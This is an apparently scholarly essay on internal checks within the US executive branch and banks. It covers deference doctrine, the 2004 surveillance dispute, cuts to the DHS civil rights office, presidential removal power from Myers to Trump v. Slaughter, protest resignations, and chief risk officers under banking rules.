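Posner (2013) distinguishes two proposals for restraining the executive: Congress and the courts could defer less to it, or officials within it could defer less to the President. Conditional deference would combine these proposals. It has a precedent in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), where the Supreme Court said the weight of an agency's view depends partly on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter.

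This incentive to accept internal review works only if a lawsuit is likely. Suppose a president values a policy at 100 units, and courts uphold 50% of policies that skipped internal review and 80% of those that passed it. If someone is certain to sue, the review is worth 30 units to him, and he will accept it even if delay and compromise reduce the policy's value to him by 10 units. If only one such policy in ten reaches a court, the review is worth 3 units, so he skips it. Katyal most wanted internal checks in areas such as secret surveillance and military strikes, which rarely reach a court.

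A president could also fill the reviewing offices with loyalists and win deference for a decision that nobody had really questioned. To detect this, judges would have to examine who said what inside the executive, which they have traditionally been reluctant to do. Supporters of the unitary executive theory object that a court would be penalising the President for overruling his own subordinates. Courts also have less deference to offer as a reward than they did in 2009. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean, although they may still give weight to an agency's careful reasoning.

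Since 2025, many judges have withdrawn a related kind of trust, the presumption of regularity. Under this presumption, courts assume that the government follows the rules and tells the truth, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets It Right* explains. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted more than 35 cases by mid-September 2025 in which courts distrusted the government's information or representations, and more than 60 by November 20. Just Security had identified 90 by March 2026.

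These judges were mostly reacting to statements they found unreliable, so they were not applying conditional deference. But the effect may be similar, because an agency benefits from honest records and lawyers whom judges believe. Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025) reports that Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department, sees an urgent need to protect the presumption. Without it, courts might have to test the government's account of even routine decisions.

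### The surveillance dispute of March 2004

The surveillance programme that the Justice Department refused to certify in 2004 began after the attacks of September 2001. It let the National Security Agency intercept some communications and collect data about others without warrants. President Bush renewed it every few weeks, and before the 2004 refusal the Attorney General certified each time that it was lawful. John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel who knew about it until 2003. His successors reviewed his work and concluded that part of the programme, the bulk collection of data about internet messages, lacked an adequate legal basis.

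In March 2004 the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, was seriously ill in hospital, and his acting replacement, Deputy Attorney General James Comey, refused to certify the programme. On the evening of March 10, the White House counsel and chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his signature. Comey rushed there to stop them. He told the Senate in 2007 that Ashcroft had supported the department's objections and had said that Comey was now in charge. The President renewed the programme the next day anyway. On March 12 he met Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, who were ready to resign along with several colleagues, and within about a week he decided to change the programme.

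The threat was credible partly because the officials could resign without anyone's permission. Bush could not deter them by threatening to fire them, since they were already prepared to leave and senior lawyers usually find other work. Their refusal also mattered to the people running the programme, who relied on the department's certification to assure them that they were not breaking criminal wiretapping law.

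Acting together made the threat much stronger. The White House could have explained one departure as a personal decision. If each resignation independently had a 15% chance of prompting a serious inquiry, ten resignations would have had about an 80% chance of prompting at least one (1 − 0.85¹⁰). These figures are illustrative and probably understate the effect, because ten people leaving in the same week would have looked suspicious.

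No court or congressional committee forced Bush to act in March 2004, but he had reason to expect trouble from outside if the officials left. Congress could have called them to testify, the Senate would have had to confirm their successors, and Bush faced an election in eight months. In his memoir, he recalled thinking of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating him, and the Attorney General and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order. Nixon resigned the next year, when he faced impeachment.

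The officials achieved only part of what a full internal check would have. They objected more than two years after the programme began, largely because the White House had kept it secret from most of the department's lawyers. Other warrantless surveillance continued, and the public did not learn of it until December 2005. In July 2004 the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance approved the disputed bulk collection on a different legal basis, and it resumed after a pause of about four months. Threats to resign also have a drawback as a regular check, because officials who carry them out lose their influence and the President can nominate more compliant successors.

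### The Homeland Security civil rights office

*Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger 2013) examines small offices that Congress or a president places inside an agency to protect a value that the agency's main mission may crowd out. Its main example is the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties in the Department of Homeland Security, which runs border and immigration enforcement. Schlanger led the office in 2010 and 2011. The office's staff could join working groups, comment on drafts, investigate complaints and report to Congress, but they could not give orders to border agents.

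Schlanger saw two constant dangers for such offices, impotence and capture. If officials object too often, colleagues may stop inviting them to meetings, but those who try hard to stay welcome may start to think like the colleagues they are supposed to check. She argued that an office's influence and commitment both depend crucially on support from outside it, such as from Congress, the White House, the courts, other agencies or campaign groups.

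Congress gave the civil rights office considerable support. It created the post of civil rights officer in 2002 and widened the officer's duties in 2004. In 2007 it required the department to provide enough staff and information and to tell the office's head about proposed policies in advance. Schlanger's *What's Behind DHS's Abuses* reports that Congress often gave the office more money than the department requested.

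The office achieved some changes. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026) describes complaints from an aid group on the Mexican border about patients deported from hospital without their medical papers. The office investigated for years, and in July 2024 the department accepted four of its five recommendations. But about 70% of the complaints the office received led to no investigation, and the department could reject the office's recommendations.

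Staff told ProPublica that in early 2025 the department deleted dozens of investigative memos from its website and that the office's travel budget for checking detention centres fell to $1. On March 21 the department told nearly all employees of the office, and of two ombudsman's offices that handled immigration complaints, that it was abolishing their jobs. A spokeswoman said the offices "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations." Schlanger replied that Congress had created the civil rights office to restrain operations that threatened people's rights.

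The department also relied on the wording of the statutes, which mention a civil rights "Officer" rather than an "Office". Schlanger called this reading nonsense, since one person could not do all the work Congress had assigned. Forty-nine members of Congress protested against the cuts, but the majority did not reverse them. In July 2025 Congress approved more than $170 billion in new spending on border and immigration enforcement, which was set to expand the department's operations even as its civil rights office shrank.

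Three organisations sued in April 2025. The dismissal notices had referred to the offices' "dissolution", but officials denied in court that they planned to abolish the offices. On May 22 the acting civil rights officer promised a staff of about 20, and the next day the judge refused to halt the cuts, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, a timeline of the case. The civil rights office had employed 147 people before the cuts. Isacson and his co-authors found that by December it had two full-time employees besides its leaders, and about 25 to 30 contractors. A later press report based on court records put the total at about 40.

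The office had 778 complaints under investigation or awaiting review on the day of the cuts. In February 2026 the department told the court that the office had issued no recommendation memos since the cuts. The earlier reform on medical papers also proved fragile. In May 2025 the Border Patrol discharged an injured woman without information about her surgery, and she was back in Mexico before her doctors there could obtain it. Seven months later, the aid group learned that the department had closed her complaint without investigating it.

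The lawsuit made officials keep at least a small office and answer questions under oath. Much of what outsiders know about the cuts comes from that testimony, and the office's reports to Congress are years behind. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for investigators who visit detention centres. In May 2026 the department closed the detention ombudsman's office, citing a lack of funding, although the statute creating it was still in force.

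### What lawsuits could do in 2025

President Trump issued 225 executive orders and 114 proclamations between his inauguration in January 2025 and the end of the year. His actions led to about 600 legal challenges. By early 2026, about 30% of district court decisions had gone against the administration or halted its actions while a case continued. The other 70% did not necessarily find the government's conduct lawful, because a judge may refuse emergency relief without settling the underlying dispute, as in the Homeland Security case.

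Courts were most effective when they could give a particular person a clear remedy. By the end of November 2025, at least 225 judges, including 35 Trump appointees, had ruled against the administration in more than 700 cases about immigrants' right to seek release from detention. Broad orders were harder to obtain and keep. The Supreme Court limited lower courts' power to block a policy nationwide, although plaintiffs can still bring class actions or ask a court to set aside an agency's rule. By late December, the Court had granted, at least in part, 23 of the administration's 32 emergency applications.

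The administration did not fully comply with some court orders. Just Security counted 26 cases of noncompliance by November 20. In The Regulatory Review's *The Uncertain Future of the Separation of Powers*, the law professor Peter Shane cites a Washington Post finding that plaintiffs had grounds to accuse the administration of defying or evading orders, or of similar conduct, in a third of the cases it had lost. An accusation is weaker evidence than a judge's finding, but even a dispute about compliance takes time, and an agency's dismissed staff find other jobs in the meantime.

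Courts also cannot replace a legislature that chooses not to act. Members of the minority party have few powers of their own, so House Democrats had to sue over limits on their visits to immigration facilities. Law360's *Judge Stays ICE Oversight Visit Case Pending Appeal* reports that in 2026 a judge put their case on hold while the government appealed an order easing those limits.

### Norms without an enforcer

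Some scholars think an internal check can work without an outside enforcer. *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* points out that executive officials swear to support the Constitution and often have to settle constitutional questions without court guidance. According to Sinnar (2018), the law professor Adrian Vermeule argued that conventions, unwritten rules that officials feel bound to follow, are crucial to protecting agencies' independence. For decades after Watergate, for example, White House staff generally stayed out of individual criminal prosecutions, although no statute required them to.

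Outside enforcement rests on norms too, because courts have no army and depend on officials to carry out their orders. If those officials obey only because someone else will punish them, whoever punishes them must also have a reason to obey, and so on. At some point, people have to follow a rule because they accept it.

This is a good argument against treating courts as the whole explanation for lawful government, and norms probably account for most day-to-day compliance when a head accepts them. But the 2004 dispute gives only limited support to the idea that norms are enough to restrain a head who rejects them. The officials objected out of legal conviction, but Bush may have given way because they persuaded him, because he feared exposure, or both. Jack Goldsmith, who led the Office of Legal Counsel during the dispute, later wrote that the decade after 2001 had brought strong constraints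 on the presidency, which he credited to "democratic (and judicial) control" (quoted in Renan 2020).

The Homeland Security case is harder to reconcile with the view that norms are enough. The civil rights office had existed for more than 20 years under presidents of both parties, yet leaders who regarded its work as obstruction nearly emptied it in about two months. In January 2025, Trump dismissed many inspectors general, the agencies' internal investigators, despite the custom that new presidents leave them in place.

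An outside enforcer can help even though it depends on norms itself. A president may be able to ignore a private objection from one lawyer. But once a court has ruled, prison officers, payroll clerks and many others know what the law requires of them, and he needs all of them to go along if he wants to disobey the ruling.

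## The power to dismiss

The officials who opposed President Bush in 2004 were ready to resign, but most officials want to keep their jobs. A head who can dismiss them therefore has influence over every check they operate.

Removal power, the head's power to dismiss subordinates, can defeat the other checks without abolishing any of them. If two rival offices object to a plan, the head can replace both directors. If a rule requires another office's consent, she can appoint someone who will give it. If an official has to report to Congress in June, she can dismiss him in May. The offices and rules still exist, so outsiders may not notice the change.

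The head can have a junior official dismissed even if she lacks the legal power to do it herself. She can order his superior to dismiss him, dismiss the superior if he refuses, and give each successor the same order until one agrees.

### When an official objects

An official deciding whether to speak, like the one in the earlier job-protection example, follows a simple rule. She objects when

value she places on objecting > chance of dismissal × cost of dismissal to her.

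Conscience and professional reputation raise the left side. Job protection lowers the chance of dismissal, and savings or a good outside offer lower its cost.

Suppose 200 officials know about an improper decision. Each would lose 100 units of value if dismissed, and the value they place on objecting is spread evenly between 0 and 50 units. If they think an objector has a 5% chance of dismissal, the expected loss from objecting is 5 units, so the 180 officials who value objecting at more than that will object. The head would have to dismiss 9 of them to make the 5% estimate accurate. The table shows what happens as the threat grows.

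| Chance of dismissal | Officials who object | Dismissals needed to carry out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 9 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 |
| 40% | 40 | 16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The head dismisses the most officials when the threat of dismissal is moderate. Once officials believe that objecting carries a 50% chance of being dismissed, nobody objects, so she has nobody to dismiss. She may first need a few conspicuous dismissals to convince them, but almost none after that. A low number of dismissals is therefore poor evidence that officials feel free to speak, because it could also mean that they are afraid to object.

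The example leaves out officials who would object whatever the consequences and those who leak anonymously. It also assumes that everyone estimates the risk the same way, when officials have to guess from cases they hear about. ABC News' *Ex-immigration judge sues Trump administration, alleging she was fired over whistleblowing* (2026) reports that a former immigration judge sued the government in September 2026, alleging that it had dismissed her for raising concerns that immigration officers had unlawfully detained an unaccompanied child. A court may eventually find that the government had another reason, but until then, colleagues who believe her have cause to keep similar concerns to themselves.

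### The unitary executive argument

Supporters of the unitary executive theory argue that democratic government requires the power to dismiss. They start with Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one President and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. He can't do this alone, so assistants use his power on his behalf. If an assistant could use it against his wishes and keep her job, part of the executive power would belong to her. The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasoned this way.

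When the Constitution was drafted, the governor in most states could act only with the consent of a council. Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted a council for the national government too, because they feared that a single executive would become a king. Charles Pinckney answered that an able council would thwart the President, while a weak one would let him avoid responsibility.

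Accountability is probably the strongest argument for letting the President dismiss officials. Voters cannot dismiss a trade commissioner, but they can vote against a president. If the commissioner has job protection, the President can truthfully say that her bad decisions were not his fault. If he can dismiss her at any time, he is responsible for keeping her, and the public has one person to blame.

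Officials protected from the President also still face political pressure. They need money from Congress, so they may pay more attention to its committees instead. The majority supported this point with a passage from Kagan's *Presidential Administration*, although Kagan dissented. Protected officials aren't always neutral experts, either. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the leading case on job protection, seemed to owe his post mainly to party loyalty.

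Finally, supporters argue that if Congress can protect the leaders of any agency from dismissal whenever that seems reasonable, it could do the same for the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department. A newly elected president might then have to govern through people his predecessor had chosen.

### Replies to the argument

The Constitution does not mention a general power to dismiss officials. It also leaves it to Congress to create departments and decide what each one does, which limits how a president can carry out the laws. *President Trump in the Era of Exclusive Powers*, an April 2025 essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this is a serious problem for the theory that the President has exclusive control over carrying out the laws. If that theory were right, Congress could not assign foreign affairs to the State Department or require agencies to hear public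 comments, and almost nobody accepts that conclusion. The essay therefore treats the two branches' powers as overlapping, and points out that the Constitution's text gives no rule for deciding which should prevail.

Critics also dispute whose power commissioners exercise. *A President Unbound* objects that the majority simply assumed it was the President's. On the other view, Congress gave the power to the commission and can attach conditions to it.

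The history is also contested. When the First Congress created the first departments in 1789, it accepted that the President could dismiss their heads. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the House had not considered whether Congress could limit that power. According to NYU Law's *Legal Historians Rosenblum and Donahue Cited in Sotomayor's Trump v. Slaughter Dissent*, she wrote that most contemporary scholars consider the Court's traditional reading of the 1789 debate skewed. The majority replied that if the Constitution itself gives the President the power, Congress cannot restrict it.

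Katyal replied to Kagan that accountability to voters does little when decisions are secret, and his reply also applies to the power to dismiss. A president who can dismiss anyone who objects can also keep voters from hearing the objection. Even when a disagreement is public, voters have only one vote every four years to judge thousands of decisions.

The Harvard essay proposes a compromise for courts that won't abandon the idea of exclusive power. Article II requires the President to act faithfully, so he should have to act for public reasons, honestly believe the facts he relies on, and gather relevant information before deciding. He could still dismiss an official over policy, but probably not to protect himself from an investigation. The Supreme Court has never set out these duties in full.

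### From *Myers* to *Slaughter*

The modern law on dismissal begins with *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. The Supreme Court held that the President could dismiss executive officers without the Senate's consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote the opinion in very broad language, although the case concerned a Senate veto over dismissals rather than a rule requiring good cause.

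The Court considered a good-cause rule nine years later. President Roosevelt wanted a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that supported his economic programme, so he dismissed Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without claiming any misconduct. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, holding that Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal without good cause because the commission's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress relied on this decision for decades when it set up other independent commissions.

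After the Watergate scandal, Congress created independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials and whom the Attorney General could dismiss only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld this rule by seven votes to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). The majority thought the President could still do his constitutional job because an independent counsel had limited duties and no general control over policy. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that prosecution is an executive power and that all executive power belongs to the President.

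Scalia's view gained ground after his death. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court voted five to four to strike down protection from dismissal for the single director of a financial regulator. It recognised only two exceptions to the President's power to dismiss officers, one for expert commissions without substantial executive power and one for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no policymaking role.

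The Court largely removed the first exception on June 29, 2026. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three that the commissioners' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the commission uses executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The Court also overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

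Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, called the decision "egregiously wrong". She thought it upset more than a century of practice and left lower courts to work out which officials were still protected from dismissal. Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that it also gave the President control of these commissions' powers to write rules and judge disputes. Congress had granted those powers on the understanding that the commissions would be independent.

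The majority did not define executive power. It also left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal, and it did not rule on lower-ranking officers or ordinary civil servants.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways Congress could still restrain commissions, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission acts. On a five-member commission with no more than three members from one party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from outside that party. The President could dismiss members who refused to vote his way, but the commission would then lack the votes to act until he filled their seats. The rule would stop him from using the commission's powers, but it wouldn't force the commission to do anything he opposed, and it could also block useful decisions.

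### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined. She was the first governor a president had tried to dismiss in the central bank's 111 years, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Cook sued, and a lower court let her stay in her post.

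On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court voted 5–4 not to let Trump remove her while the case continued. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three *Slaughter* dissenters in the majority. The law firm Paul, Weiss sets out the two main steps in the Court's reasoning.

The majority first held that the statute, which allows the President to dismiss a governor only "for cause", requires a cause that shows unfitness for the post. A wish for a more agreeable governor is not enough. The President also has to explain the evidence and give the governor a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, which Trump had not done. Without such requirements, a president could dismiss a governor on any pretext and the protection would mean little.

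Second, the majority explained why the Constitution allows the protection. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816, influenced the money supply without full presidential control. The majority concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition of keeping political interference out of monetary policy. A president facing an election may want low interest rates now even if they cause inflation later.

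The distinction is hard to defend on principle. The Federal Reserve also regulates banks, which looks much like the executive work that led to the FTC losing its protection. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the rule in *Slaughter* should apply to both. Sotomayor asked why only an agency that sets monetary policy should escape it. Kavanaugh defended the distinction on more practical grounds, warning that even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could cause turmoil in the world economy. This suggests that the Court may accept an internal check when the harm from losing it is immediate and obvious.

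The ruling did not settle whether Trump can eventually dismiss Cook. Bomboy (2026) notes in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that Kavanaugh's opinion left open the possibility that Trump could try again with proper notice and evidence.

### How far down the power reaches

The Merit Systems Protection Board decides career officials' appeals, and its members had the same statutory protection as the FTC's commissioners. Trump dismissed one board member, Cathy Harris, in February 2025 without giving a reason. The Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while she sued, and in December a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The President can now probably dismiss the board's members at will.

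The administration has also argued that Article II lets it dismiss career officials directly, on the grounds that their statutory protection is unconstitutional. Schedule Policy/Career instead moves jobs out of that protection.

Maurene Comey had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for nearly ten years. She received the top rating in every annual review from 2019 to 2024, according to *Can the Attorney General Remove Assistant U.S. Attorneys at Will?* (Bednar, 2026). In July 2025, the Justice Department dismissed her by email, citing only Article II and the laws of the United States. She believes she was dismissed because of her father, James Comey, the official who refused to certify the surveillance programme in 2004 and later became a prominent critic of Trump.

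In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, the government argued that Congress cannot limit the dismissal of prosecutors because they use powers that belong to the President alone. Judge Furman (2026) rejected this argument on October 26, 2026. He held that Comey's dismissal broke the Civil Service Reform Act and that nearly two centuries of Supreme Court decisions generally allow Congress to restrict the dismissal of lower-ranking officers. He added that a lower court may not assume that newer cases have implicitly overturned those decisions. He awarded Comey back pay up to December 2025, the month in which he inferred she had taken another job.

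Judge Furman ruled Maurene Comey's firing unlawful 15 months later, when other prosecutors had long since taken over her cases. *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that the Justice Department plans to appeal. *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* (Chuzi, 2026) cites a second ruling, in the case of an employee named Comans, that also challenges the government's theory. Chuzi, who represents dismissed employees, expects both rulings to help others who received similar letters.

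Higher courts could still disagree. In the ABA Journal, Metzger called the language in *Slaughter* "extraordinarily broad" and noted that the majority made no exception for the civil service, although other precedents protect it. The phrase "his subordinates" could cover almost everyone in the executive branch if the Supreme Court applied it literally.

Immigration judges are an important test of the power to dismiss because they decide whether the government may deport people, yet they work for the Justice Department. Tania Nemer was dismissed 15 days after Trump's inauguration, during her two-year probationary period. She sued, alleging discrimination and a violation of her right to free speech. The government argued that Article II allowed the dismissal anyway. On December 1, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan called this position "sweeping" and let both claims proceed, according to Naham (2026),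 in *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'*.

Sooknanan did not decide whether Nemer's allegations were true. Her ruling also protects employees less than Furman's, which held that the government needs a good reason to dismiss a protected employee. Sooknanan held only that Article II does not excuse certain bad reasons. In a separate case, a federal appeals court agreed in June 2026 to a full hearing for two other dismissed immigration judges (Schumacher, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Grants Full Hearing to Fired Immigration Judges*).

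### Resigning instead of obeying

An official who expects dismissal can refuse an order and leave. Two Justice Department cases, the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973 and a dispute in 2025, show how much the result depends on what other institutions do next.

In October 1973, the special prosecutor Archibald Cox was investigating the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building and the attempted cover-up. He demanded recordings of President Nixon's conversations and refused to accept edited summaries. On Saturday, October 20, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, and a department regulation allowed dismissal only for "extraordinary improprieties". He refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed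 Cox that evening.

The two refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours, but they showed the public that Nixon's own senior lawyers considered the order wrong. Members of the House introduced impeachment resolutions within days, and Nixon agreed to hand over the first tapes. Less than two weeks after dismissing Cox, the administration named a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, and promised not to dismiss him without the support of congressional leaders. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to surrender more tapes. One of them showed him trying to obstruct the investigation, and he resigned in August.

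On February 10, 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop their corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Bove wrote that he had not assessed the strength of the evidence. He argued that the case was interfering with Adams's re-election campaign and his ability to help with immigration enforcement. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the Manhattan office, thought this amounted to trading a dismissal for political help. She objected in a letter to the Attorney General and resigned. Adams and Bove denied making such a trade.

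Bove transferred the case to a unit in Washington, where several senior lawyers also resigned. At least seven prosecutors had left by the time a veteran of the unit agreed to sign the request on February 14, reportedly to spare his colleagues.

The government needed a judge's permission to drop the case, and it asked to keep the option of bringing the charges again. In April, Judge Dale Ho dismissed them permanently instead. He said he could not force the government to prosecute, but that leaving the charges open would make the mayor appear dependent on the administration's goodwill. The prosecutors' letters were useful because both sides wanted the case to end, so neither had reason to raise the objections in them.

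The 2025 resignations helped expose the order, and the judge removed the threat of new charges, but the corruption case still ended. Congress did not force the administration to change course. In July, the Senate confirmed Bove as a federal appeals judge by 50 votes to 49.

Control of Congress probably explains much of the difference. Nixon's opponents controlled both houses in 1973, while Trump's party controlled both in 2025. Nixon also already faced a congressional investigation and a court order for the tapes, so the resignations alone did not force him from office.

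In both cases, the head needed only one person to carry out the order, and a larger staff makes it easier to find someone willing to sign. If each official independently has a 90% chance of refusing, for example, three officials will all refuse about 73% of the time (0.9³), but 30 will all refuse only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

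## Chief risk officers and the three lines of defence in banks

Unlike an American president, a chief executive cannot claim a constitutional power to dismiss a subordinate who objects. She works for a board of directors, and a regulator can require her to get the board's consent before dismissing the person who checks her.

Banks have made the best-documented attempt to build such checks inside profit-seeking firms. A loan or trade can bring in fees and bonuses this year and losses several years later, and some of those losses may fall on taxpayers. Most large banks therefore have a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees how much risk the bank takes but doesn't run the businesses that take it. They also use the three lines of defence, a scheme in which business units are responsible for managing their own risks, a separate risk function challenges their decisions, and internal audit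 examines the work of both.

### One trade, three lines

Suppose a trading desk at a large national bank may hold up to $500 million of corporate bonds. It already holds $450 million, and a trader wants to buy another $100 million.

The trader and her manager are the first line. They know the bonds best, they may earn a bonus if the price rises, and they are accountable for the risk. The purchase would take them $50 million over their limit, so they have to buy less or ask for a higher limit.

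The risk department is the second line. Its staff measure the position themselves and review the request. They also check risk across the whole bank. If ten desks each hold $450 million of bonds from the same industry, every desk is within its limit, but the bank has $4.5 billion at stake in one industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expects the risk department to set limits on such concentrations. This expectation is part of the 2023 edition of its "heightened standards" for large banks.

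The desk might buy the bonds without permission. The same standards require the bank to have a procedure for deciding whom to tell about such a breach, which in serious cases can include the board and the OCC. They also require a written explanation of how the bank will resolve it.

Internal auditors, who report to a committee of the board, are the third line. Months later, they may check whether the desk reported its position accurately and whether the risk department followed up. That is too late to stop this trade, but the auditors can discover if the risk department never rejects a trade.

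A bank's risk department remains a rival to the trading desk only if the risk staff don't depend on the traders for their jobs and pay.

### What makes a chief risk officer independent

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out the usual protections in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). National authorities decide how to apply them. The table compares the principles, as summarised in BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), with the OCC's standards and the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023). The Federal Reserve's rule covers holding companies, which own banks.

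| | Basel principles | OCC standards | Federal Reserve rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Banks generally, in proportion to size and complexity | National banks with at least $50 billion in assets | Holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets |
| Route to the board | Access to the board | Unrestricted access to the board and its committees | Reports directly to the board's risk committee and to the chief executive |
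| Dismissal | Board or its risk committee approves | Board or its risk committee approves | No rule |
| Pay | Bank prevents conflicts of interest | Board or its risk committee approves | Must be consistent with objective assessment of risk |
| Duty to speak up | Reports all material risks | Tells the board about significant disagreements with the chief executive | Reports new risks and weak controls to the risk committee |

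A parallel rule from the Federal Reserve (2023) covers holding companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion.

Pay matters because it can turn a checker into a partner. Suppose a deal has a 95% chance of earning $10 million and a 5% chance of losing $300 million. On average, the bank loses

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −$5.5 million.

If the risk officer gets 1% of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss, she expects to gain $95,000 by approving it. A fixed salary, or a bonus that depends on how well she judges risks, removes this incentive.

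Board consent makes dismissal slower and more visible. The Basel Committee also wants a bank to disclose publicly that it has removed its chief risk officer, and to discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The chief executive then has to justify the dismissal to people she does not command. But a board that admires its chief executive may consent after little discussion, and the OCC's standards call for only two of its directors to be independent.

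The risk officer mainly exercises power through escalation, or taking a disagreement to someone more senior. Under the OCC's standards, her department must also tell the board if the chief executive fails to hold business units to the bank's risk rules. The board can then oppose the chief executive's decision. The standards do not give the risk officer a veto, although a bank may choose to grant one. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on internal governance discuss a veto over loans, investments and limits, but only for decisions made below the bank's top management body, such as those of a trader or a head of lending.

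### Looser rules since 2025

In December 2025, the OCC proposed to raise the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. According to the OCC (2025), this would reduce coverage from 38 banks in 31 banking groups to eight banks in five groups. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. It also asked whether it should repeal the standards altogether.

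The OCC argues that the standards are so detailed that they distract boards from their main work, and that smaller banks could design better systems for their own risks. It also wants examiners to spend less time on policies and paperwork and more on risks that could cause large losses. In support, it cites 2023 congressional testimony that supervisors had focused on banks' procedures and neglected their financial condition.

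Paperwork adds a modest cost. The OCC estimates that record-keeping would take 3,776 hours at each of the eight banks that would stay covered, about what two full-time employees work in a year. The time of directors and senior managers probably costs more, and the estimate leaves some of it out.

As of early September, the OCC's list of final rules for 2026 did not include the change, though it did include the April repeal of separate standards that required large banks to plan how to recover from a crisis.

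In 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed its own governance standards. Its Federal Register notice cited reports that poor governance and risk management had contributed to that year's bank failures. The FDIC withdrew the proposal in March 2025. In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to focus on material financial risks and limited their reviews of past conduct, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a move away from concerns about process and documentation.

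The Federal Reserve also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). If the change applies to the rule on chief risk officers, fewer holding companies will have to employ one.

Bank supervisors enforce these internal checks from outside. If examiners must point to a material financial risk, they may find it harder to object when a bank stops inviting its risk officer to meetings, because this is only a process problem until losses occur.

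### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

The best-known evidence that they do is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. They studied 72 large American bank holding companies and built a risk-management index from the companies' public filings. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if she was a senior executive and among the best-paid, and if her pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The index also covered the board's risk committee, including its members' banking experience and how often it met.

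During the 2008 financial crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better profits, better stock returns and lower tail risk, which measures how badly a company's shares do on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, so it may lose less in a crisis even if the officer changes nothing. Suppose 50 banks are cautious and 50 are bold, and 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have strong risk departments. In a crisis, 10% of cautious banks and 40% of bold banks suffer heavy losses, regardless of how strong their risk departments are. Heavy losses then hit 8 of the 50 banks with strong departments (16%) and 17 of the 50 with weak ones (34%). Strong departments appear to more than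 halve the risk, although they have no effect in this example.

Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by using each bank's score from the previous year and allowing for lasting differences between banks. Because risk officers were not assigned to banks at random, these methods cannot rule out the possibility that a bank became more cautious and promoted its risk officer as part of the same change. The index also measures rank and pay, which show how much a bank values its risk officer but not whether she stopped any deals.

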